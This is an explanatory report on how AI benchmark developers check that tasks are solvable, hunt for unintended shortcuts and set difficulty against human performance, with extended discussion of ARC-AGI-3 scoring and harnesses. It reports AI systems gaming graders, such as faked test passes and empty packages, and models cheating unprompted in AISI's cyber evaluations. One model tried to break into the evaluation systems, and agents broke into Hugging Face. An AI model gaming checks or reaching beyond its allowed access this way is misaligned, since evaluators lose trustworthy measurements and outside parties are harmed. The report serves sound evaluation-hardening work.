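Other people's results support the claim that the games can be solved. Liu and colleagues recruited their own players and recorded successes on all 25 public games. Outsiders can't test the private games this way, but AI systems have now played many of them. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% on the 55 games of the semi-private set, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. Reaching that score requires completing almost every level.

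### How other benchmarks check solvability

Ten testers per task would be expensive for a benchmark of long professional jobs. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) contains 108 computer tasks, such as submitting an expenses claim with evidence from several websites, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Two annotators independently complete each task. They also check whether the grader captures the intended result and weights each part of the work sensibly. The developers revise a task if the annotators disagree, and remove it if it remains ambiguous or impossible.

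Two completions in two attempts are stronger evidence that a task is manageable than two in ten. If half of qualified people could do a task, two annotators would both succeed only a quarter of the time, provided each had one attempt and nobody revised the task in between. But annotators who also inspect the grader are poor substitutes for newcomers, because the grader's checks can reveal what the instructions left out.

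Testing only a sample of tasks takes less work. In *RoboWits*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AI to generate 200 puzzles for a simulated two-armed robot, such as getting a cube out of a container too narrow for the robot's gripper. Three annotators controlled the robot by hand in 60 randomly chosen tasks. They had two minutes per trial and could retry each task. They solved all 60, averaging between 1.5 and 2.5 trials depending on the type of task.

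This result is strong evidence about the set as a whole, but it doesn't establish whether any particular one of the 140 tasks the annotators didn't try can be solved. If eight of the 200 tasks were impossible, a random sample of 60 would miss all eight about 5% of the time. A few impossible tasks would hardly change an average score over 200, but they would matter to a researcher studying the tasks that no robot had solved, because they would all be in that group.

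*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether AI agents can still use skills they have learned on a website after the site changes. Agents attempt its 355 tasks under six conditions. In some, the developers rearrange the page or cover it with a pop-up that the agent has to close. The developers checked by hand that there was at least one way to complete each task under every condition, and revised or discarded any task that a change had made impossible.

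Chen and colleagues state that this check doesn't measure human performance. They don't need such a measure, because they compare each agent's performance on the original and altered pages. If an agent completes a task on the original page but fails on the altered one, the check rules out impossibility as the explanation. It doesn't show whether, or how often, a newcomer would find the route, and they warn readers not to assume that people would score 100%.

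### What a human solution leaves open

A person may solve a task in a way its author did not intend. The RoboWits annotators solved all 60 tasks but judged the intended solution feasible in only 55, so they must have solved the other five another way. This may be harmless in a benchmark of creative problem-solving, but a task can pass a human test even when its intended solution doesn't work. The annotators also judged that two of the tasks had shortcuts.

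Success also doesn't prove that the solver understood the task. In half of the successful attempts that Liu and colleagues recorded, players described at least one rule only roughly. One player won tu93, a maze game, after noticing that an enemy followed the player's path and planning to lead it on a detour, without working out how far behind it would be. People's successes provide little evidence about ways to win that people wouldn't think of trying. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that 18 of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games could register a win when one version of the software crashed.

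A successful solution also shows only that the grader accepts that solution. In the hotel challenge, a pilot player who saves the flag without a line break will pass, and the engineer won't learn that the grader rejects files that have one. This is less of a problem in ARC-AGI-3, where a level ends as soon as the player meets its winning condition by any method. The problem is more serious in ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and submit a single correct picture. If the examples fit two rules equally well, some people recorded as failing may have given a valid answer. The foundation allows two guesses per task partly for this reason.

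Adding more solvers helps mainly when they work in different ways. After its annotators have finished, XLANG Lab has several AI agents attempt each task, because agents may find solutions that the task's author didn't anticipate. The developers then look for correct work that the grader has marked down, for example because of a harmless difference in formatting. Depending on the case, they make the grader more flexible, make the instructions more precise, or remove the task.

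A task may be solvable even if every tester fails it. A game that one person in five can solve will fail the two-out-of-ten rule 38% of the time, so the foundation's rejected candidates probably include some sound games. The foundation has suggested that the tasks it rejected from ARC-AGI-2 could be the basis for an even harder benchmark. It would first need to separate the hard tasks from the ambiguous ones, which it can't do from the original test results alone.

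Failures by AI systems are just as hard to interpret. In July 2026, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level of cd82. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its record of a long game. Anthropic advises treating a task as probably broken if a strong model never passes it, but that advice would have been misleading here. The human results were the better guide, since eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 had finished it.

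## How do testers look for unintended shortcuts?

People who solve a task honestly rarely notice easier ways to pass, so developers have to search for shortcuts separately. Their methods range from a script that runs in minutes to a public contest that lasts a month. It makes sense to start with the quickest methods, because running an agent that takes no actions can expose faults that an expert might otherwise spend a day finding.

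### Doing nothing

An agent that takes no action should fail every task. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty replies on tau-bench's airline tasks, and it passed 38% of them. An agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passed 35%.

The empty replies passed because some of the tasks are deliberately impossible. In these tasks, a customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, checks the rules and refuses, leaving the booking unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so the grader counted its empty reply as a success.

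It is reasonable to test impossible requests, since a real customer-service agent must sometimes refuse. But the grader rewarded agents for avoiding wrong actions without checking for a right one. It could have required the agent to tell the customer which rule forbids the change. The slides for a talk on the same research, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, list reciting every possible answer as another trivial strategy that works on tau-bench.

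Running an agent that does nothing takes almost no effort, but it catches only the tasks that an agent can pass without acting. In the hotel challenge, the idle agent would fail because it never creates the flag file, and the engineer would still not know that FLAG{hello} passes.

### Random play

In a game with only a few possible moves, a player who presses keys at random will sometimes win. After the ARC Prize Foundation released preview games in July 2025, its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) acknowledged that some of them had been "too friendly to random search".

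*ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation tested every game in the finished benchmark with automated random play. In the first round, a program takes up to 50,000 random actions and must not win any level by accident. In the second, it takes a million and must not beat any level after the first. The third round, also of a million actions, covers all the levels and checks for crashes and corrupted screens as well. A crash can become a shortcut, as was possible in most of the public games.

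The developers also estimate the chance of a random win directly. Starting from a level's opening position, a program tries the available actions and records the resulting positions. It merges sequences of moves that lead to the same position, producing a map of positions joined by moves. In a complete map, a won position has a winning chance of 1 and a lost position has a chance of 0. The chance at any other position is the average of the chances at the positions its moves lead to, and solving these equations gives the chance from the start. If the map is incomplete, treating every unexplored position as a loss gives a lower bound, and treating every one as a win gives an upper bound.

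The foundation allowed at most one random win per 10,000 tries at a level, except on the opening levels, which were deliberately easy. In the game ls20, random play wins the opening level once in 355 tries, so a program playing at random would have an even chance of winning it within 246 tries. At the normal limit, it would need about 6,900 tries for the same chance.

The scoring makes this exception fairly harmless. Later levels carry more weight, and in a six-level game the first level contributes only a twenty-first of the score. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as the human baseline earns 1% of the credit for a level. The foundation also caps the credit for very fast wins, so an agent that finds a two-move exploit in a level that takes people 20 moves cannot distort the whole game's score.

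Random play is a poor substitute for an agent that searches with even a little intelligence. It also works only when there are few choices. A program that typed random characters into the hotel challenge's command line would not find the flag in any practical amount of time, even if the flag were in an open file.

### Solutions that must fail

For tasks like the hotel challenge, developers can write wrong solutions and check that the grader rejects them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AGIBenchmark* for 24 kinds of everyday, business and technical task, such as rebooking a disrupted train journey or matching invoices to orders. They wrote 147 wrong solutions, four to ten for each kind. One wrong solution for each kind uses information that the user has since corrected. In some tasks, the software gives an unclear reply after an operation such as a payment, and one wrong solution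 repeats the operation even though the first attempt worked.

The benchmark gives separate verdicts on whether the agent reached the goal, obeyed the rules on the way and reported accurately. Each deliberately wrong solution had to fail on exactly the point it was written to test. Otherwise, a wrong solution with an accidental typo would fail no matter what the grader checked, and the developers would learn nothing from it. An agent that immediately declared itself finished also had to fail every task.

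Developers can write wrong solutions only for mistakes they have thought of, so four reviewers searched AGIBenchmark's tasks for other shortcuts. The reviewers also wrote unusual but correct solutions to see whether the grader would reject them. The developers fixed every problem the reviewers found.

Even so, a few errors remained. After the experiment, an AI coding assistant wrote a second grader from the task descriptions, and the developers compared the two graders on all 1,080 attempts. Their verdicts differed in 12 cases. The second grader was wrong in nine of them, and the original was too lenient in the other three. For example, the original accepted a purchasing report that described a cheaper quote as more expensive. All three attempts failed on another point, so these errors didn't change any overall result.

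### Attackers who try to pass without doing the work

An expert red-teamer can look for faults that nobody anticipated. In the hotel challenge, the engineer might hire a security tester to get a pass by any means except SQL injection. The tester could try made-up flags, search the machine for leftover files and look for ways to interfere with the grader.

Most published figures on searches for unintended shortcuts come from AI attackers, because researchers can run them on thousands of tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that guides an AI coding agent through an attack on a whole benchmark. The agent first works out how the evaluation runs and where the grader relies on something a test-taker can change. It then compares the design with eight known types of flaw. Finally, it builds an exploit and runs it through the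 benchmark's official procedure. The exploit may use only the information and actions available to a model in a normal evaluation.

Wang and colleagues tried this on ten well-known benchmarks and found 219 flaws. On nine of the ten, BenchJack's exploits earned near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the exploit was a nine-line file that changed every test's reported result to a pass. The most damaging flaws were in the benchmarks' basic design. Often the agent worked in the same environment as the grader, or the grader relied on output that the agent could alter, so one exploit worked on nearly every task. Buntz reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (2026) that the Berkeley team scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks in a forerunner of this project.

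Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, looked instead for shortcuts specific to individual tasks. They took 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work and told three leading models to pass them without solving them as intended. More than 40,000 attempts produced 395 suspect tasks, and further attempts confirmed shortcuts in 331 of them. The most common exploit was a program that passed all the tests but did none of the real work.

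Many tasks had several shortcuts. One task required a virtual display with three screen sizes. Attackers passed it by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process in place of the real one, or replacing the tool that reports the screen sizes. Blocking one of these shortcuts would have left the other two open.

An attacker can pass by solving the task honestly, so a pass doesn't prove that there is a shortcut. Attackers solved the task honestly in 1,216 of the 4,848 passing attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in nearly half of its passes, despite its instructions. Bercovich and colleagues used an AI judge to separate honest solutions from shortcuts and checked some of its verdicts by hand.

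The totals are less certain than they look. Among later papers from the same group, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 exploitable tasks, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 409. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, the earlier paper and these two report 14, 13 and 47 respectively. All three report 3,632 successful exploits, which suggests that the researchers changed how they counted tasks rather than finding new exploits. BenchJack defeated nearly all of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks by exploiting a single design flaw. A count of exploitable tasks therefore means little unless the researchers say what kind of exploit they were looking for.

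Whether attackers find a shortcut also depends on whether they can read the grader's code. KernelBench, a benchmark that asks for faster programs for graphics chips, scores a submission by dividing a reference program's running time by the submission's. An attacker can therefore raise the score by slowing down the reference program. On one task, none of 49 attackers without access to the code found this trick. Attackers who could read the code found it twice, and one of their programs was scored as 93,862 times faster than the reference.

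Zeng and colleagues measured how much seeing the grader's code helps models find shortcuts, using 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with three attempts at each. Without the code, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a shortcut in 37% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 in 87%. With the code, Gemini found one in 95% and Claude in 100%. If a red-teamer who has not seen the code finds nothing, that is fairly weak evidence that the task has no shortcut. Showing red-teamers the code is sensible even though the models under test will not see it, because a stronger model may later guess what the code contains.

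### Models that cheat without being told to

Evaluators can also find shortcuts by reading the records of ordinary test runs. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of its own cyber tests, in which it had not asked any model to cheat. The institute counts an attempt as cheating if the model tried to reach the goal by an unintended route, either by acting outside the task's scope or by breaking its rules.

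Every model in the study tried to cheat in some attempts. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the study tested five models and that GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating was 14.1%. Claude Mythos Preview's rate was 7.8%, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026).

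The institute used an AI monitor to read the records, and tested it against examples of cheating that people had already identified. The monitor may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. The rates cover all attempts at cheating, most of which may have achieved nothing. Staff read the records behind the institute's published scores and, to the best of their knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated any score. However, the study would not include cheating that both the monitor and the staff missed.

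Questioning the models could not replace reading the records. When questioned, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

In the most serious case, the institute had misconfigured a challenge so that nobody could solve it, and the model kept looking for another way to pass. It eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

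A similar pattern appeared on a larger scale with *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on its tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which analyses the incident, cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a shared message board. Pilot players who remove impossible tasks therefore also remove one of the main reasons agents look for shortcuts.

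### Contests and outside teams

A public contest brings in people with ideas the developers would not have had, and gives them a reason to keep trying. The ARC Prize Foundation ran a 30-day contest in the summer of 2025. Entrants could practise on three public games, and the foundation scored their software on three hidden ones. It received 12 entries and tested eight.

The winning entry scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels, but it took 255,964 actions, or about 14,000 per level, whereas the sixth level of one public game takes about 50. It had learned which actions changed the picture on the screen and concentrated on those. The runner-up mapped the positions it had seen and avoided unproductive moves. Both relied on chance to find a winning combination, but they were much better at it than a purely random player would be. The contest therefore revealed a weakness that the foundation's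 random-play tests would have understated.

The foundation also worked with outside teams, including one from Duke University, which built software to help a language model play. The results varied widely when the foundation ran this kind of software on games the software's builders had not seen. On a version of the game tr87, Duke's software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the software.

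The foundation concluded that a strategy written by people could produce much of a score that was meant to reflect the model's own ability, and decided not to use such software for its official leaderboard. Pilot players could not have exposed this shortcut, because it lay in how the foundation might have run the test rather than in the games.

Contests are expensive, and the organiser has to publish some tasks that could otherwise stay secret. If a contest rewards high scores, entrants also have more reason to use a shortcut than to report it. A bounty for each confirmed shortcut would encourage reporting, but the organiser would need clear rules about what counts as a shortcut.

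### Why human testers miss shortcuts

A person who knows the intended route tends to look for variations on it. Someone who has read the hotel challenge's reference solution will probably try other ways of injecting code before checking whether anyone can open the manager's notes by typing in their address. This puts reviewers and the task's author at a disadvantage, but a red-teamer can avoid the problem by attacking the task before reading the solution.

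People also can't make nearly as many attempts as software can. If each of the 40,000 attempts behind *Terminal Wrench* had taken a person ten minutes, the search would have taken nearly 6,700 hours, more than twice the total time spent on all the attempts in METR's human baseline. This makes people especially likely to miss rare shortcuts. If one attempt in 200 uncovers a particular shortcut, a tester who makes ten attempts has a 5% chance of finding it, while a program that makes a thousand has a 99% chance.

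Some shortcuts are also too silly for a professional to consider. An engineer who has to install a display driver would be unlikely to think of installing an empty package with the same name, because the empty package would be useless in any real job. A tester may also think of a shortcut like this but dismiss it, assuming that no grader would accept it. Trying the shortcut would usually be quicker than working out whether it would succeed.

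People find some shortcuts that AI attackers miss. Zhong and colleagues used one AI model both to attack 77 Terminal-Bench tasks and to repair their graders, then tested the repaired tasks with a stronger model. The stronger model's success rate fell from 39% on the original tasks to 17% on the repaired ones when it devised its own attacks, but only from 50% to 39% when it followed strategies that human researchers had proposed. Zhong and colleagues think some human discoveries require creative leaps that agents don't yet make.

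Developers could measure how much their testers miss by planting shortcuts on purpose. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this with AI agents, placing leaked solutions or tests in 89 tasks and recording whether an agent opens them. If a red-teamer found six of ten planted shortcuts, the developer could expect that they had missed a good number of real ones too. The estimate would understate how many were missed if the planted shortcuts were easier to find than the real ones.

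### When is an unexpected solution a shortcut?

Organisers of security contests are more relaxed about unintended solutions. rCTF's guide advises them to leave a challenge alone once a team has solved it, even if another team later finds an unintended solution. They can release a corrected "revenge" version as a separate challenge, but players can then compare the two versions to find the unintended solution, and the extra points make that one challenge count for more.

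Gynvael Coldwind, a security researcher, recalls that years ago some teams in security contests attacked the contest's own systems, since changing a number on the scoreboard could be easier than solving the challenges. Many people at the time considered this within the spirit of the competition.

The contest organisers have a point, because finding a route the author overlooked is a large part of good hacking. Every team can look for the same unintended solution, so the contest can still rank them fairly on the day, which is all it has to do. An evaluation, however, has to support a claim about what a model can do elsewhere. A team that rewrites the scoreboard has shown skill, but its score no longer indicates how many challenges it can solve.

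A developer can treat an unexpected solution as legitimate if it meets three conditions. It achieves the result that the instructions asked for, and not merely a pass. It stays within the stated rules. And it requires the ability that the score claims to measure. The hotel challenge shows how these conditions can come apart:

| Route | Achieves the result? | Within the rules? | Ability shown | Verdict |
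|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injecting code through the search box instead of the username box | Yes | Yes | SQL injection | Legitimate |
| Breaking in through an unrelated flaw | Yes | Yes | Breaking into websites | Legitimate only if the score claims to measure break-ins in general |
| Typing the address of the manager's notes | Yes | Yes | Almost none | Shortcut |
| Submitting FLAG{hello} | No | No | None | Shortcut |
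| Attacking the computer that runs the grader | No | No | Possibly a great deal | Shortcut |

The third condition is the hardest to apply, because it depends on what the developer wants to claim. ExploitGym's strict rule, quoted in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, requires an agent to capture the flag and convince an AI judge that it "genuinely leveraged the intended vulnerability". This is right for a benchmark about exploiting particular vulnerabilities, but if the developer claimed to measure hacking ability in general, the same rule would underestimate the best agents.

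### Closing a shortcut without blocking honest work

When a developer changes the grader to block a shortcut, the new version may reject honest solutions too. This happened to Zhong and colleagues on KernelBench, where they tested each repair only against the reference solution. That solution didn't use the standard method shown in the task's instructions, so nobody noticed when the repairs blocked that method. The final grader stopped every attack in their test but also rejected every honest solution. They then had an AI model relax the two repairs responsible, and the grader accepted more than 90% of honest solutions while still stopping the attacks. On Terminal-Bench, the acceptance rate for ordinary attempts fell from 76% to 65% even though an AI solver tried each repaired task.

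Zeng and colleagues added more safeguards. Before accepting a repair, they checked that it hadn't weakened the test or changed the task, ran a collection of known honest solutions through the new grader, and had an AI solver attempt the task from the instructions alone. If the solver succeeded in a new way, they added its solution to the collection. With these checks, the success rate for honest attempts stayed within about two percentage points of its original level.

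Moving the grader to a separate machine, where the agent can't tamper with it, blocks many shortcuts. In the same study, when Claude Opus 5 had a list of known exploits, this step alone cut its success rate from 95% of attempts to 18%. It made almost no difference when the model could read the grader's code, because the model could still submit work that passed the tests without doing the task. Repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the success rate in that case from 96% to 63%.

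Wang and colleagues also found that one round of repairs is rarely enough. Their repairs stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when they ran it again. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four had sounder designs to begin with, and three rounds of repairs brought their share below 10%.

Some shortcuts can't be closed by changing the grader. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times. Inside the task's software, a file that the agent has overwritten and removed looks the same as one it has only deleted. The developer has to either rebuild the environment so that the difference is visible or drop the task.

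## How is difficulty set against human performance?

Even after a developer has shown that people can solve a task and has removed the shortcuts, readers need to know how hard the task is. How to interpret a 60% score depends on whether the tasks take a professional ten minutes or ten hours.

Difficulty can mean at least four things. The engineer who wrote the hotel challenge might label it "medium". An experienced penetration tester might read the reference solution and estimate that a colleague would need 45 minutes. The engineer could also ask some testers to attempt the challenge, then either time those who succeed or count them.

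The label is the least useful of these, since two authors may label the same task "medium" and "hard". An estimate in minutes uses a common scale, but an expert who has read the solution can easily forget the time a newcomer would spend on dead ends.

Measured times and success rates both come from real attempts, but they can rank tasks in opposite orders. Everyone who tries might find the one suspicious line in a huge server log, but take six hours. A riddle might take two minutes for the one person in ten who solves it. The riddle is then harder by success rate, even though the log search takes 180 times as long. Neither measure necessarily matches how hard a task is for an AI. AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

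### The trouble with timing only successes

Developers usually estimate how long a task takes by averaging the times of the people who finished it, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

Suppose ten testers would need one, two, three and so on up to ten hours to finish a task, but anyone still working after five hours gives up. Five testers succeed, in an average of three hours. If all ten had kept going, the average would have been 5.5 hours. Suppose a second task takes each tester exactly half as long. All ten finish within five hours, and the average is 2.75 hours. The first task is twice as long as the second, but the recorded averages are almost the same.

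So an AI that completes the first task gets credit for three hours of work instead of 5.5, which makes AI look less capable than it is. This bias is larger for harder tasks because more people give up on them.

The developer could record each failure as "more than five hours" instead of discarding it. In the example, half the testers finished within five hours, so the median time must be at least five hours. But this method assumes that everyone who stopped would have succeeded eventually, and that they stopped for reasons unrelated to how the work was going. METR's contractors could earn more by moving on to an easier task, so the second assumption would often be false for them.

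### From human times to time horizons

METR based its difficulty ratings on more than 800 human attempts. Kwa and colleagues rated most tasks by the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow tester. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve passes 50%.

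METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. Most of its longest tasks still have only estimated times.

AISI calculates a similar figure for its cyber tasks but requires an 80% success rate. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. With any single model left out, the later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

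Errors in the human times could matter more, depending on which tasks they affect. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's time horizon would be too, but the measured rate of progress would not change. Errors in only the long tasks' times would be worse, because they would change that rate. Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to eight hours in 14 months. That is three doublings, or one every 4.7 months. If the "eight-hour" tasks really take four hours, there have been only two doublings, or one every seven months.

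AISI also has the least human data on its long tasks. Its cyber suite contains six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which should take 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. AISI had limited both models to a fairly small amount of computation. Without this limit, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. For models this strong, adding longer tasks would help more than collecting more human attempts at these six.

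AISI also has two cyber ranges, simulated networks for multi-step attacks, but leaves them out of the calculation because two are too few. Press reports give both 14 and 20 hours as the human time for one of them, The Last Ones, so either figure is best treated as approximate. The difference is about half a doubling, or about two and a half months of progress at the rate AISI estimated in February. AISI's article on time horizons gives no human time for the range and measures progress by how many of its 32 steps a model completes.

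### First-solve times in security contests

Public security contests offer a cheaper measure of human time because they record how long the first team took to solve each challenge. Cybench, a benchmark published in 2024, uses these first-solve times to measure the difficulty of 40 challenges from four contests. The times range from two minutes to nearly 25 hours. In Cybench's original tests, models working without hints solved no challenge that had taken the first team longer than 11 minutes.

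First-solve times are real times set by skilled people who were trying to win. But they come from the fastest team, whose time is likely to be shorter when more teams enter. If 100 teams each have a 5% chance of solving a challenge within an hour, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. The challenge would then have a first-solve time of under an hour, even though about 19 out of 20 teams needed longer or never solved it.

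Contests can also push the figure up, because the clock keeps running while a team sleeps or works on something else. A challenge that nobody tried until the second day will look very hard. Several people may also have worked on the winning solution at once. A first-solve time of one hour is therefore not equivalent to a METR rating of one hour, which describes a typical successful professional working alone.

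### How ARC-AGI-3 compares actions

The ARC Prize Foundation scores AI systems on ARC-AGI-3 by the number of actions they take, such as key presses and clicks. Thinking doesn't count as an action for people or AI. Counting actions avoids comparing human time with computing time, which depends on the hardware, and it penalises a system that tries everything until something works.

For each level, the foundation divides the human baseline by the number of actions the AI took and squares the result. If the baseline is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the score before any cap is:

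(*h* / *a*)²

An AI that matches the baseline on a level scores 100%, and one that takes twice as many actions scores 25%. An AI that doesn't finish the level scores zero. The foundation averages the level scores in each game, giving later levels more weight, and then averages the game scores.

*ARC-AGI-3* squares the ratio of human to AI actions in its score. It argues that without squaring, an AI that took twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit, and the score would not distinguish near-human play well enough from much clumsier play. The forum commenter momom2 sees no reason for the squaring and points out that it makes the score informative mainly for systems close to human level.

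Both are right about the effect. An AI that finished every level of every game in three times the baseline would score 11%, the same as one that played a ninth of the games perfectly and failed the first level of all the others. Only the first has learned how every game works. Publishing the share of levels completed alongside the score would distinguish them.

The foundation also stops an AI once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. By then, the AI could score at most 4% on that level, so *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible. But the AI also can't play the later levels, which carry more weight. When Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, raised the limits on both actions and running time for GPT-5.6 Sol, its score on the public games rose from 47% to 52%, which is a modest gain but more than negligible.

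### The April 2026 revision

At launch in March 2026, the human baseline was the second-best result among about ten players. According to The Decoder, the foundation excluded the top player to filter out exceptional performances. But the second-best player can also be lucky. In at least one level, players couldn't tell at the start which route was shortest, and a wrong early choice made it impossible to match the lowest action count. An AI that guessed wrong lost much of its score even if its reasoning was sound.

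ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) reports that the foundation changed the baseline to the median player on 14 April. The choice of baseline matters because the score squares the ratio of the baseline's actions to the AI's. An AI that takes 40 actions scores 25% if the baseline is 20, because (20/40)² is 0.25, and 56% if the baseline is 30.

The ARC Prize Foundation found that this change and another made the same day raised both human and AI scores by about half a percentage point. That is a tiny gain for a person, but the best model at the time was scoring only 0.5%.

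The "median player" is the median of those who finished the level, and the foundation takes the slower of the two middle players if the number is even. This player's rank among everyone who tried therefore varies from game to game. All ten players finished the public game r11l, so the baseline for its last level comes from the sixth-best of ten. Only three of 13 players finished su15, so the baseline there comes from the second-best of 13.

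The revision also did not change the baselines for levels that only two or three people finished, because the median player, as the foundation defines it, is then also the second-best. This applies to the last levels of five of the 25 public games, assuming the old rule also ranked players level by level. These levels are among the hardest, carry the most weight, and have baselines that depend on the fewest people, so luck probably still matters most there.

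### The 115% cap

The second change raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, which lets a high score on one level make up for a low score on another. Under the old maximum, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one finished below 100% overall. The score for a whole game still cannot exceed 100%, and an AI must complete every level to reach that.

The foundation's paper is inconsistent about the highest possible score for a level. Its text gives 115%, but its formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132%. ARC Prize's current rules support the text. Han and colleagues, who used the official scoring software, also report that it squares the ratio before capping the result at 1.15.

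The difference can be large. Suppose an AI easily beats the baseline on the first five levels of a six-level game, and the baseline for the last level is 50 actions. The AI can take up to 63 actions on that level and still score 100% for the game under the current rules, compared with 113 under the paper's formula.

This also means that an AI can score 100% even if it is somewhat slower than the human baseline on a few levels. The foundation's announcement of the change describes a score of 100% as beating every level at or above the median player's efficiency, but that was true only under the old cap.

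### The latest scores and the dispute over interfaces

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By November 2026, several models scored close to the maximum, but these results depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves.

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the "provider adapter", uses features that the model's developer built for long tasks. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

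| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

All the newer scores except the last figure in the table come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports results the foundation released on 4 December. The last figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness used. It was probably an adapter, because the figures *Results* gives for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match the adapter runs. Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness but lower with the adapter, so the choice of harness changes the ranking.

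The dispute began in July, when OpenAI objected to how the foundation had tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it dropped the oldest part of the game record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

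The organisers kept the harness simple because they wanted to measure what a model could do with an unfamiliar game, as people have to at the test centre, and because they had seen how much a harness designed around the games could raise a score. A common harness also lets them compare companies on equal terms.

But OpenAI's settings were not designed for ARC-AGI-3, and people don't forget their reasoning after every key press. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, agreed that general-purpose settings are fair if all users can access them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if the settings and costs are clear. The foundation has since begun reporting both kinds of score.

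The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because it gives the model something closer to an ordinary memory. The standard harness is better for comparing models with one another. Journalists have mistakenly compared scores from one with scores from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. Even at its lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best score on the standard harness.

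People also see each game screen as a coloured picture, while the official harness gives it to the model as a grid of numbers. When Han and colleagues replaced the numbers with images, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on the public games, compared with its official score of 13.3%. They caution that the two figures are not strictly comparable because they accessed the model differently.

The images may have helped mainly by saving space. A grid of numbers takes up about 4,000 tokens (the units in which a model processes its input), while an image of the same screen takes about 300. In the researchers' full system, which could look up any earlier screen, the model did about as well with numbers as with images. This suggests that the original disadvantage had more to do with memory than with how the model perceived the screen.

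Some differences favour the AI. The human testers had no notepad and could not run code, whereas in one set of experiments GPT-6 Astra wrote its own maze-solving and planning programs for the games. ARC Prize warns that those results reflect the model and its tools together.

Instructions also affect the comparison between models and people. Han and colleagues told their models to finish each game in as few actions as possible, and Claude Opus 5 then completed all 25 public games with 57% fewer actions than the human baseline. The foundation's players had no such instruction, and their bonus didn't depend on how many actions they used, so they had more reason to save time than actions. Giving people the same instruction might have narrowed the gap, but probably wouldn't have closed it.

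### Skilled players or average ones?

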